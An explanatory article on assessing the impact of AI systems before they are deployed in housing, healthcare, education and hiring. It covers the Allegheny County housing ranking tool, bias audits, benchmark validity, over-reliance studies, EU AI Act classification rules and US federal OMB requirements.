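# Pre-deployment impact assessment of AI systems in healthcare, education and employment

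## What a pre-deployment impact assessment is

A pre-deployment impact assessment is a documented study of how an AI system is likely to affect people, which an organisation carries out before using the system. It should inform the decision whether to use the system and, if so, with what safeguards. Hospitals face that decision with software that sorts patients, schools with software that grades or admits students, and employers with software that screens applicants. The form comes from environmental law, which since 1970 has required US federal agencies to study the effects of a major project before approving it. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) describes AI versions ranging from open-ended questionnaires to graded scorecards, so two documents with the same title may have little in common.

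### A county that ranks people for housing

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has far more people asking for housing help than places to offer them. About 550 households were waiting at any time and about 50 places came free each month, according to 2017 figures in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (Castillo, Martín Zamorano et al., 2020). The county commissioned this review before it launched a new ranking tool.

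Until 2020, county staff ranked applicants with the VI-SPDAT, an interview questionnaire widely used in the United States. They then switched to the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a set of statistical models that researchers at Auckland University of Technology developed with the county. The models use county records of jail stays, court cases, child welfare, health care and earlier use of homeless services. They estimate each person's chance of three events in the following 12 months: a jail stay, an inpatient stay for mental health, and four or more emergency room visits. The estimates combine into one score from 1 to 10, and a higher score moves a person up the queue.

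Suppose a second city wants to buy this system. The developers can hand over test results from Allegheny's records. The city still has questions to settle before first use:

- Is a high chance of jail or hospital a good reason to house one person before another? A city might prefer to put families first, or whoever has waited longest. Statistics cannot settle that.
- Whose records are thin? Someone who has just moved to the area, or who is fleeing an abusive partner, may have left few traces in local databases, and the models can take a short record for a low risk.
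- What will staff do with the score? Allegheny planned for one employee to check it against what the caller had said, and for a second to work through the top of the list in whatever order was manageable.
- How can an applicant find out about a wrong score and get someone to correct it?
- Is the tool better than what it replaces? The VI-SPDAT interview took 45 minutes and covered drug use and mental health diagnoses, and a 2018 county analysis found that it failed to pick out the people at greatest risk.

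A vendor knows its software but rather little about where and how it will be used. The same output can affect people quite differently depending on who uses it. Platform's *Living by the Score in Social Housing* describes social landlords that score applicants' finances. Some respond to a poor result with debt advice, and one large housing association reported refusing only three social rent applicants in two and a half years. A stricter landlord could use the same result to refuse applicants. Coda Story attributed the harm from the VI-SPDAT, a well-meant questionnaire, largely to city administrators who let it replace human decisions entirely.

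### Providers, deployers and the risk that is left

Discussions of impact assessment often distinguish providers from deployers, and the most widely used definitions are in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A hospital, school or employer that buys a finished product is normally only a deployer, but an organisation can be both. Allegheny County commissioned its tool and runs it under the county's name, so it would probably have both roles if Pennsylvania were in the EU.

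The same article defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It doesn't define residual risk, which ordinarily means the risk that remains after safeguards. As a safeguard for thin records, Allegheny staff give applicants a short survey, the Alt-AHA, in several situations, including when the county's identity record for the person is less than 90 days old. This catches newcomers, but a long-time resident who has never used a county service passes the 90-day check and may still get a misleadingly low score unless staff notice. That danger is a residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

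A high-stakes domain is an area of life in which a wrong decision can deprive a person of their health, schooling, work, home or liberty, and the damage is hard to undo. The phrase is descriptive, whereas "high-risk system" is a legal category in the AI Act, with duties attached.

### Four checks that people mistake for it

In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that its product meets legal requirements before selling it. For high-risk systems, the AI Act's requirements cover matters such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, all in relation to the purpose the provider has declared. Applied to the housing tool, the assessment would show whether the developers had tested their models properly and written usable instructions, but not how many homes a particular city has free or whether its staff have time to question a score. Providers can demonstrate compliance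 most easily by following official technical standards, but only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the late standards among the problems that made compliance harder than expected.

A bias audit compares a system's outcomes between groups. Allegheny's pre-launch review was largely a bias audit, although it is labelled "impact assessment" on the cover and "audit" in the page footers. Castillo and colleagues compared risk scores by race, gender, age, disability and veteran status. They also compared false negative rates, meaning the share of people who suffered one of the three events whom the model had rated low-risk. They found no large disadvantage unexplained by differences between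 the groups. They did find a small gap that might come to disfavour women, inconsistent results for veterans, and so few under-18s in the training data that they advised against scoring them at all. Usefully, the county could act on all of these findings before launch. But the reviewers left the scope of the county's housing policy out of their audit and wrote that it needed a separate assessment. Because a bias audit only compares groups, a tool that served every group equally badly could also pass.

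An audit of a system in use draws on records of real decisions. In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues examined 6,542 assessments of single adults in Allegheny from January 2018 to March 2022, before and after the switch. They measured whether each assessment led to enrolment in a housing programme.

| | White clients | Black clients |
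|---|---|---|
| Enrolled, before the switch | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| Enrolled, after the switch | 23.3% | 19.5% |
| Assessed with the Alt-AHA survey, after the switch | 24.5% | 11.8% |
| Enrolled, among those with the survey | 30.0% | 15.4% |

Both groups gained, but the gap between them remained. When the models' own score determined a person's priority, the two groups enrolled at similar rates. The disparity was mainly among people who had taken the survey, which white clients took twice as often, largely because the county had poorer data on them.

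When a client has both scores, the higher one counts, and this rule, which is separate from the models, may have mattered here. It has a decent justification, since a client with few records may still have real need. But Cheng and colleagues found the two scores essentially uncorrelated. If two unrelated scores are each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, each averages 5.5, but the higher of the pair averages 7.15. Real scores are less evenly spread, but a group that gets the second score more often will still tend to move up the queue. The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because Black clients in the survey group were less likely to enrol even at the same score. Eligibility factors such as chronic homelessness and veteran status probably account for part of the difference.

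These findings are tentative. Only 399 assessments involved the survey, and the racial difference within that group lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for demographics and eligibility. The launch also coincided with the pandemic, and the tool's lead developer is one of the four co-authors. The audit does establish that deploying models with similar scores across races does not necessarily close the racial gap in service. This finding came after the county had assessed more than two thousand people with the new tool.

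The racial difference was partly foreseeable. In the data from before the switch, white clients already had a lower average data-quality rating than Black clients (0.87 against 0.96). An assessor who followed the whole process from first phone call to housing offer, and asked which applicants would take the survey, could have found the difference in advance, but tests of the models alone would not have revealed it.

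The last of the four is the data protection impact assessment, or DPIA. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one before any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. A European city with a tool like Allegheny's would have to justify using jail and mental health records and explain how it would keep them secure. This would take considerable work for a tool like Allegheny's original design, which used 964 variables. In principle, a DPIA can also address discrimination, because the legal test covers rights and freedoms in general.

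Practice seems to be narrower. In *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries and reported low adherence to established methods and a perceived neglect of the interests of the people whose data is involved. The sample is small and came through the researchers' contacts and referrals, but these professionals are, if anything, likely to be more conscientious than most. Interviewees discussed building rights assessments on top of DPIAs, and some worried about assessment fatigue. Reusing the factual groundwork makes sense, but the city would still have to work out what happens to the people at the bottom of the list.

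### Where the method comes from

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on 1 January 1970. It requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement, later called an environmental impact statement, before taking any major action with significant environmental effects. The statement covers the expected effects, unavoidable harms, alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources.

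In the 1990s, governments and privacy regulators in countries such as Canada, New Zealand and Australia adapted the idea to personal data, creating the privacy impact assessment. The GDPR made a version of it a legal duty across the EU from May 2018. Assessments of algorithms followed, and their designers mostly chose a questionnaire format.

That choice affects what assessors notice. Johnson and Heidari gave 38 students three existing questionnaires and asked them, in teams, to assess an imaginary video chatbot. Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. Only one questionnaire had a question about children, and several students who filled it in later listed effects on children as a top concern. A single class session without significance tests is slight evidence, but the pattern fits Allegheny, where reviewers tested the models thoroughly and the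 problems arose in the surrounding process.

### A duty to look, without a duty to stop

Assessments of AI systems have also inherited a procedural approach from early environmental law. NEPA imposes a procedural duty, which requires certain steps, in this case study and disclosure, but leaves the result to whoever is in charge. A substantive duty would instead require or forbid a particular result.

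The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), about a proposed ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. The Forest Service had compared five levels of development, from none to a resort with 16 lifts, and had outlined ways to limit the damage to air quality and to a herd of mule deer. Opponents argued that it needed a complete plan for limiting the damage before it could grant a permit. The Court unanimously disagreed, writing that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency must discuss such measures in reasonable detail but need not adopt them, so the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost.

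The Court defended this arrangement on the grounds that officials learn of the harm before they commit resources, and that publication lets outsiders comment and gives other authorities time to act. Much of this defence depends on publication, because an assessment that stays in a vendor's or an employer's files may inform the people who wrote it but puts no outside pressure on them. Other laws can set hard limits. The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to jeopardise a protected species, however good their assessment is, and anti-discrimination law can similarly restrict a housing or hiring tool.

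Critics on the other side think that procedure has had too much force. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that some lower courts turned a purely procedural obligation into a weapon against major infrastructure, though it notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge. In that 2025 case, about a railway in Utah, Justice Kavanaugh called the statute "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", according to E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews*. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* reports that the Court also held that the agency did not have to consider the effects of upstream and downstream projects separate in time or place from the railway. The ruling does not govern AI, but AI impact assessments raise a similar question of scope. An assessor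 who considered only Allegheny's models would have left out the survey and the eligibility rules.

The GDPR requires more than disclosure. If a DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data, and the authority can forbid the processing.

### Who requires what in December 2026

The DPIA duty already applies in the European Union. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, including the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires of certain deployers. The rules for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Canada requires federal agencies to complete a scored questionnaire for automated decision systems. The US federal government requires its agencies to test and assess the uses it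 classes as high-impact AI. Colorado passed an impact assessment duty that would have covered private companies, but repealed it before it took effect.

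## Testing what a system can do and judging what it will do to people

A capability assessment measures how well a system performs defined tasks under stated conditions. AI developers publish many of them, mostly as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with known answers. A hospital or employer that buys a system because of its score assumes that the benchmark resembles the job, that the system will perform as well on local people, that users will apply its output sensibly, and that the people affected will be better off. An impact assessment has to find evidence for each of these assumptions.

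| Inference | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From benchmark score to the real task | Repeated tests on ordinary inputs, in the format people will actually use | The benchmark omits the hard part of the job or measures something else |
| From the real task to the local population | Local validation, meaning a test on the deployer's own population and workflow | The condition is rarer locally, so most alarms are false |
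| From the system to the person using it | Trials with real users, including cases where the output is wrong | Users leave out facts, ignore good advice or accept bad advice |
| From the user to the person affected | A comparison of outcomes with and without the system | A correct output brings no help, or other rules decide who gets it |

Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. In Allegheny County, for example, similar model scores across races did not close the gap in enrolment.

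### What a score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) treats validity as a precondition for asking whether an algorithm is fair. One of its examples comes from the criminal courts. Developers who want to predict which defendants will reoffend often train their models on re-arrests, because nobody has a record of every crime. But police arrest some racial groups more often than others even for offences the groups commit at similar rates, so a model that predicts re-arrest well can still be bad at predicting reoffending. Testing it on more cases would not expose the problem, because the test data also counts re-arrests instead of actual reoffending.

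A similar doubt applies to the Allegheny housing models, which use jail stays and emergency room visits as proxies for a person's need for a home. Developers can check a proxy against a later event that should go with it. Another Allegheny tool scores reports of child abuse and neglect by the chance that the child will end up in foster care. Its researchers showed that children with high scores were also at greater risk of a later hospital visit for an injury. That is decent evidence, but Coston and colleagues repeat a warning that the second measure may have the same flaws as the first. Families who easily come to official notice may appear more often in both sets of records.

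Creators of benchmarks for general-purpose models often skip this stage. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, cite a review of 445 benchmarks. The creators of 21.7% of them did not define what they were measuring, and only 16% ran any statistical test of the benchmark itself.

The format of a test question can change the result. An earlier study had reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. That figure came from 64 answers to variants of four cases, in which the model had to choose one of four letters and could not ask the patient anything. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, used their own asthma emergency case to test five other models in two formats.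 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Two of Anthropic's Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The team then ran 60 of the original study's cases through six models. Here the models scored slightly lower with free text than in the exam format, 78.7% against 81.8%. On the four emergencies, every free-text answer marked as not urgent enough had still told the patient to see a doctor that day. Test scores can therefore exaggerate a danger as well as hide it. A deployer will learn most from a test in the format its users will see.

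Most published scores also reflect single attempts, whereas a system in use handles similar cases repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, ran every question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

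| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Part of the drop comes from requiring repeated correct answers. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). Astra did much better than that because its errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Clustering raises the average on this measure, but a person with a case like one of these questions can try again and get the same wrong answer.

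Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its consistency by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks. Deployers should therefore test a system at the reasoning effort they plan to use, and on their own forms and images if the job involves any.

These figures are not error rates for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed. Individual human raters also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly. For a hospital or school, the relevant comparison is with the consistency of its current staff, which it may never have measured.

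### The same test result in two populations

Tests of a system that raises alarms usually report its sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose that both are 85% and that two organisations each run the system on 10,000 people. In one, 2% of people have the condition, and in the other 20% do.

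| | 2% have the condition | 20% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 2,000 |
| Correct alarms | 170 | 1,700 |
| Missed cases | 30 | 300 |
| False alarms | 1,470 | 1,200 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 10.4% | 58.6% |

The bottom row is what statisticians call the positive predictive value. With prevalence meaning the share of people who have the condition, the formula is:

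(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Both organisations bought the same capability, but in one of them about nine alarms in ten are wrong. A more sensitive system would hardly help there. Even if it caught all 200 cases, only 12% of its alarms would be right, because the false ones come from the 9,800 people who do not have the condition. Specificity would have to rise to 98.8%, with sensitivity unchanged, for 58.6% of alarms to be right, as they are in the other organisation. A buyer looking for something rare should ask about specificity first.

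The effect of a false alarm on people depends on what follows it. If each one sends a nurse to take a second look, 1,470 false alarms use up a lot of time and may lead staff to ignore later alarms. If schools used an equally accurate detector to find cheating among 10,000 pupils, 2% of whom had cheated, 1,470 honest pupils would face an accusation.

The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 85% everywhere, and they often don't. Coston and colleagues borrow a distinction from social science between internal validity, whether a result holds in the setting of the study, and external validity, whether it holds elsewhere. Accuracy may change in a new setting because patients are older or sicker, or because clinicians record symptoms differently. A widely used sepsis alarm from the US health-records company Epic did much worse in an outside evaluation than in the company's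 own figures. Populations and policies also change after launch, so even a local result goes out of date.

### What people do with the output

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran an experiment on what happens when members of the public consult a capable model. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but the team ran it in late 2024 with models that are now old (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). They randomly assigned 1,298 people either to one of the models or to a control group that could use some other method, which for most meant a search engine. For scenarios covering ten medical conditions, participants had to say what they thought the problem was and what they would do about it.

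*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models given medical scenarios directly identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* adds that participants using a search engine identified it in over 40%. On choosing the right action, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care, the models alone scored about 56% and people using them about 44%. The 94.9% figure therefore overstates how useful the models are to patients, because it leaves out the user and measures only whether the illness was identified, which matters less to a patient than whether to go to hospital right away.

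Participants tended to give information in pieces, and they sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. Small differences in wording also affected the advice they received. Two people described the same kind of brain bleed to GPT-4o. One reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised getting help at once. The other reported a "terrible headache", and the model suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room.

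There seems to be no direct repeat of this experiment with 2026 models, but related work suggests that part of the gap remains. *Hx2Dx* (2026) compares models' diagnoses from a complete written case with their diagnoses after questioning a simulated patient. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, was correct 83.9% of the time with the complete case and 47.4% of the time after its own interviews. When the researchers gave it transcripts from the model that interviewed best, it reached 56.3%. Better questions recovered about 9 of the 36.5 percentage points lost. The rest were presumably lost because even the best interviewer failed to draw out some facts, or because it is harder to work from evidence that arrives in fragments.

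Hua and colleagues looked at the start of such a conversation. In July 2026 they gave three models four cases that opened with vague messages, one of them from a patient who was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. In 9 of 12 runs the model offered home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case no model asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, although the patient turned out to be a diabetic who had skipped insulin, which can be fatal. A short instruction to ask first removed the premature advice in all 12 runs, but only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. Each model ran each case only once, so the results illustrate the problem but don't establish how common it is. Still, the instruction was easy to add, and a deployer could try something similar before launch.

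A much larger study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a symptom-checking agent built on Google's Gemini. Four versions drew out more information, either with set questions or by prolonging the conversation, and the fifth let the user lead. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate, where an accurate answer meant that the person's reported diagnosis appeared among the agent's top five. The users had real symptoms, which is a considerable advance on invented scenarios. But only 1,228 of them reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and every group used an AI agent, so the trial cannot show whether people would have done better without one. It also scored the agent's list, whereas Bean and colleagues scored what the person concluded, so its accuracy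 results do not show whether users understood the list or acted on it.

Professional users have more knowledge with which to check a wrong answer, and AI generally helps them. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI outperformed people without it in 85% of studies. On average, though, people with AI did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group, so its own score was a poor predictor of how well physicians would do with it.

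The opposite failure is over-reliance, when a user accepts wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians an assistant that cites medical sources. Physicians answered each question, saw the assistant's answer and citations, and could then revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

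When the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the original answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a citation was supportive, so those already wavering may have judged it more generously. Even so, the result gives buyers reason to doubt that citations are a safeguard. A pre-deployment trial should include wrong answers with plausible sources, because average accuracy would not reveal this weakness.

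### Measuring effects on people directly

Researchers have put much more work into measuring AI systems than into measuring their effects on people. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from literature up to early 2024 for checking AI systems against ethical principles. Of these, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% assessed its output and 25.4% assessed how people interact with the output, with some measures assessing more than one. Many had little connection to the point at which somebody would experience harm, and many came with no guidance on how bad a result should be before anyone acts on it.

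Researchers at the MIT Media Lab built ImpactBench with colleagues at several other universities. It is one of the more ambitious attempts to base tests on what helps or harms people, and covers 809 measures of model behaviour that experts or earlier research associate with benefit or harm to a user's mind, body or social life. For learning, it counts guiding a student towards their own solution as beneficial and doing the task for them without any teaching as harmful. A language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the model under test, and another language model judges the transcript. Across 48,540 conversations with ten leading models, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%.

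This is more useful than a mathematics score for a school choosing a chatbot. It lists specific behaviours to look for, and anyone can read the transcripts. The six-turn format can also reveal problems that a single answer would not, such as a model that gives in when a student keeps asking for the solution.

But no real students took part in those conversations, and six turns cannot show whether a pupil's writing gets worse over a year or whether a lonely user withdraws from friends. The scenarios also deliberately put pressure on the model, so the 53.1% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users come to harm. The automated judge disagreed with the majority of human experts in about one in six of the cases they reviewed. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that researchers must ultimately relate such behaviours to validated human outcomes.

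Judging what a system will do to people requires comparing people who have it with similar people who don't, on an outcome that matters to them. Some tutoring experiments, for example, test pupils after taking the AI away. The comparison should also include whatever help the system's output is supposed to trigger, since accurately predicting that a pupil will drop out doesn't help the pupil if the school has no support to offer. Because outcomes appear only after some use, a pre-deployment assessor can rely on a small pilot or on results from a similar organisation, and should then say how much that setting differs from the planned one.

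### Whether better models make the assessment unnecessary

Many of the failures above are failures of capability, so there is some case for waiting for better models rather than writing longer assessments. Better models misread fewer images, give more consistent answers and raise fewer false alarms. In the 2% example, raising specificity from 85% to 98.8% would cut false alarms from 1,470 to about 120. Interviewing skill can improve too. Breda and colleagues found that their agent produced more accurate lists of possible diagnoses than clinicians who read the same conversations. Assessment can also do harm when it keeps a useful tool from patients. For a task where users can easily spot and correct mistakes, a deployer may need little more than a good capability test.

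Improving a model does not correct a wrong objective. A model that predicts re-arrest perfectly still does not predict crime, and a hiring model that learns from managers' past ratings will copy their prejudices more closely as it improves. A very capable system might well point out the flaw if asked, and assessors should probably ask. Someone would still have to decide what the organisation should predict, or whether it should predict anything, and that is partly a choice between values, as with the order of a housing queue.

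Over-reliance can get worse as models improve, because people have less reason to check. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and staff catch 92% of its errors, the rate at which physicians in Chanda's study held firm when no citation seemed to support the assistant. Errors then get through in 0.8% of cases. Suppose a better model is wrong in only 2% of cases, but staff trust it more and catch just 34.8% of its errors, the rate when a citation did seem supportive. Errors then get through in 1.3% of cases, so more people are harmed even though the model makes a fifth as many errors. Real staff may not relax that much, and the better model would come out ahead if they still caught more than 60% of its errors, but benchmarks don't show whether they would.

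Making a system more capable also does not give people a way to appeal. Someone whom a system has wrongly refused needs a person with the time, information and authority to reverse the decision. Better accuracy may make appeals harder, because an organisation that sees few errors has a reason to cut the staff who handle complaints, and a complaint is less believable when the system is nearly always right. Trying a different system may not help, because different systems can make the same mistake. In Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial puzzle. Together, the 18 models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but made only 11 errors in 324 attempts at its three sister versions. Similarly, if one employer's screening software misjudges an applicant's unusual record, the next employer's software could do the same.

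## Which AI systems must be assessed before use

A thorough impact assessment takes too much staff time to be worthwhile for most software, so lawmakers set a trigger, a rule that determines which systems an organisation must assess. Current triggers depend on what a system is for, how much its output counts in a decision, or how badly it could affect someone. All of them cover obvious cases, such as software that rejects job applicants by itself, but they give different results for tools that only help a person decide. One borderline case is a program that summarises job applications for a manager, who then decides whom to interview.

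### Three triggers and a summarising tool

| Trigger | Does the summarising tool need an assessment? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A list of uses | Yes, if the list includes screening job applicants | Catches trivial tools in listed fields and misses harmful ones elsewhere |
| Weight in the decision | Only if the manager relies on the summary | Depends on staff habits, which can change |
| Severity of possible effects | Yes, if losing a chance at a job counts as serious | Someone must estimate the effects before the assessment that should find them |

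A list of uses is the easiest to apply, because an organisation usually knows why it bought a tool. But a list that includes recruitment would also cover a program that only converts applications to one file format. Lists also become outdated. One written around grading and admissions would leave out a school chatbot that pupils confide in, although the chatbot might do more harm than the grading software.

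Considering how much weight a tool's output carries in a decision allows harmless tools to be exempted, but a summary can determine a decision without recommending anything. Suppose an applicant explains that she took a two-year career break for cancer treatment, and the summary mentions only the gap. A manager who then rejects her has made the decision, but based it on facts the tool had selected.

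A severity test would cover an AI system that writes hospital summaries, because omitting a patient's penicillin allergy could seriously harm the patient, regardless of how much authority the doctor reading the summary has. The difficulty is that the organisation needs a small assessment to find out whether it needs a large one. Canada accepts this and has agencies complete a questionnaire, and the score determines what else they must do.

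### The European list and its exit

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including software that filters job applications, decides school admissions, evaluates learning or sorts emergency patients. Most diagnostic software is classed as high-risk separately, because it is a medical device that an outside body must check before sale.

Article 6(3) then lets some listed systems out. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also meet at least one of these conditions:

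- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone reviews it properly.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people always stays high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work. A tool that copies degrees, dates and licences into a standard layout could plausibly count as preparatory. A tool that also adds the label "strong candidate" probably could not, because it evaluates the applicant. A tool that picks out each applicant's three most relevant achievements is harder to classify.

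The provider judges whether a system is high-risk, not the employer or school that buys it. This judgement also affects the buyer, because the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. A provider that claims its system is exempt from the high-risk category must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database.

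The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, keeping the registration duty but shortening the entry. It called the duty crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their grounds in the database. National authorities can ask for the full assessment. The change saves providers little work, since they have to write the reasoning down anyway, and makes it harder for outsiders to spot a weak claim.

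### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amendment moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The European Union blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. One lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt every unit of the same type and model. A company could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and still be selling new copies in 2032 without meeting the high-risk requirements, if the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities, such as public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design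 has not changed, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

Few AI products stay unchanged for five years, which limits the loophole. But the loophole gives vendors a reason to postpone redesigns that would make old products safer.

The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine when AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer qualifies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger people. A feature that rearranges a hospital monitor's menus would normally not qualify, but one that decides when the monitor sounds an alarm would.

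### Can practitioners classify their own systems?

Even people who aren't trying to avoid the rules find them hard to apply. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built a web tool that turned the Act's categories into questions, and tested it at a global company with more than 100,000 employees. They first watched 11 practitioners classify real AI projects. Another 67 then used an improved version of the tool on their own.

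Twenty-one of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question about whether other EU product laws applied and required an outside check. Answering it can require detailed knowledge of some 20 laws. In the observed sessions, several people misread the questions about prohibited practices because they considered how someone might misuse their system instead of its intended purpose. People also had trouble with the term "safety component", though the new definition may help.

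Schnitzer and colleagues saw misunderstandings lead to wrong classifications but did not report an error rate. The 21 people are those who noticed a difficulty, so they would not include anyone who confidently misread a question. The study also took place at an industrial company, so it provides little evidence about hospitals or schools. Participants opened definitions and worked examples most often, which suggests a public catalogue of classified systems would help more than another copy of the legal text.

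### High-impact AI in the US government

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, health and safety, and access to education, housing or employment.

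OMB's definition of high-impact AI considers both how much a decision relies on the AI's output and how severe the decision's effects are. OMB also lists uses that it presumes are high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision, including diagnosing patients, screening applicants for federal jobs and detecting fraud in government services. The list does not name school admissions or grading, though the general definition could cover them. An agency can rebut the presumption for a particular use by sending written documentation to its chief AI officer.

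High-impact uses need seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- monitoring for adverse effects
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

The assessment must cover expected benefits, costs, data quality and effects on rights. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system must look for gaps, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

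The chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves and tracks them.

Much of this predates the Trump administration. According to *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin 2026), the Biden-era memo that M-25-21 replaced also used the "principal basis" test, but had separate categories for rights and safety. M-25-21 added the pilot exemption and dropped the requirements to give public notice and let people opt out. The White House's *Fact Sheet* presents the change as a move away from a "risk-averse approach" and towards faster adoption, with closer scrutiny for the uses that need it. Langevin worries that agencies with few staff, including some whose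 tools most affect poor people, will struggle to build their own procedures.

### After the April deadline

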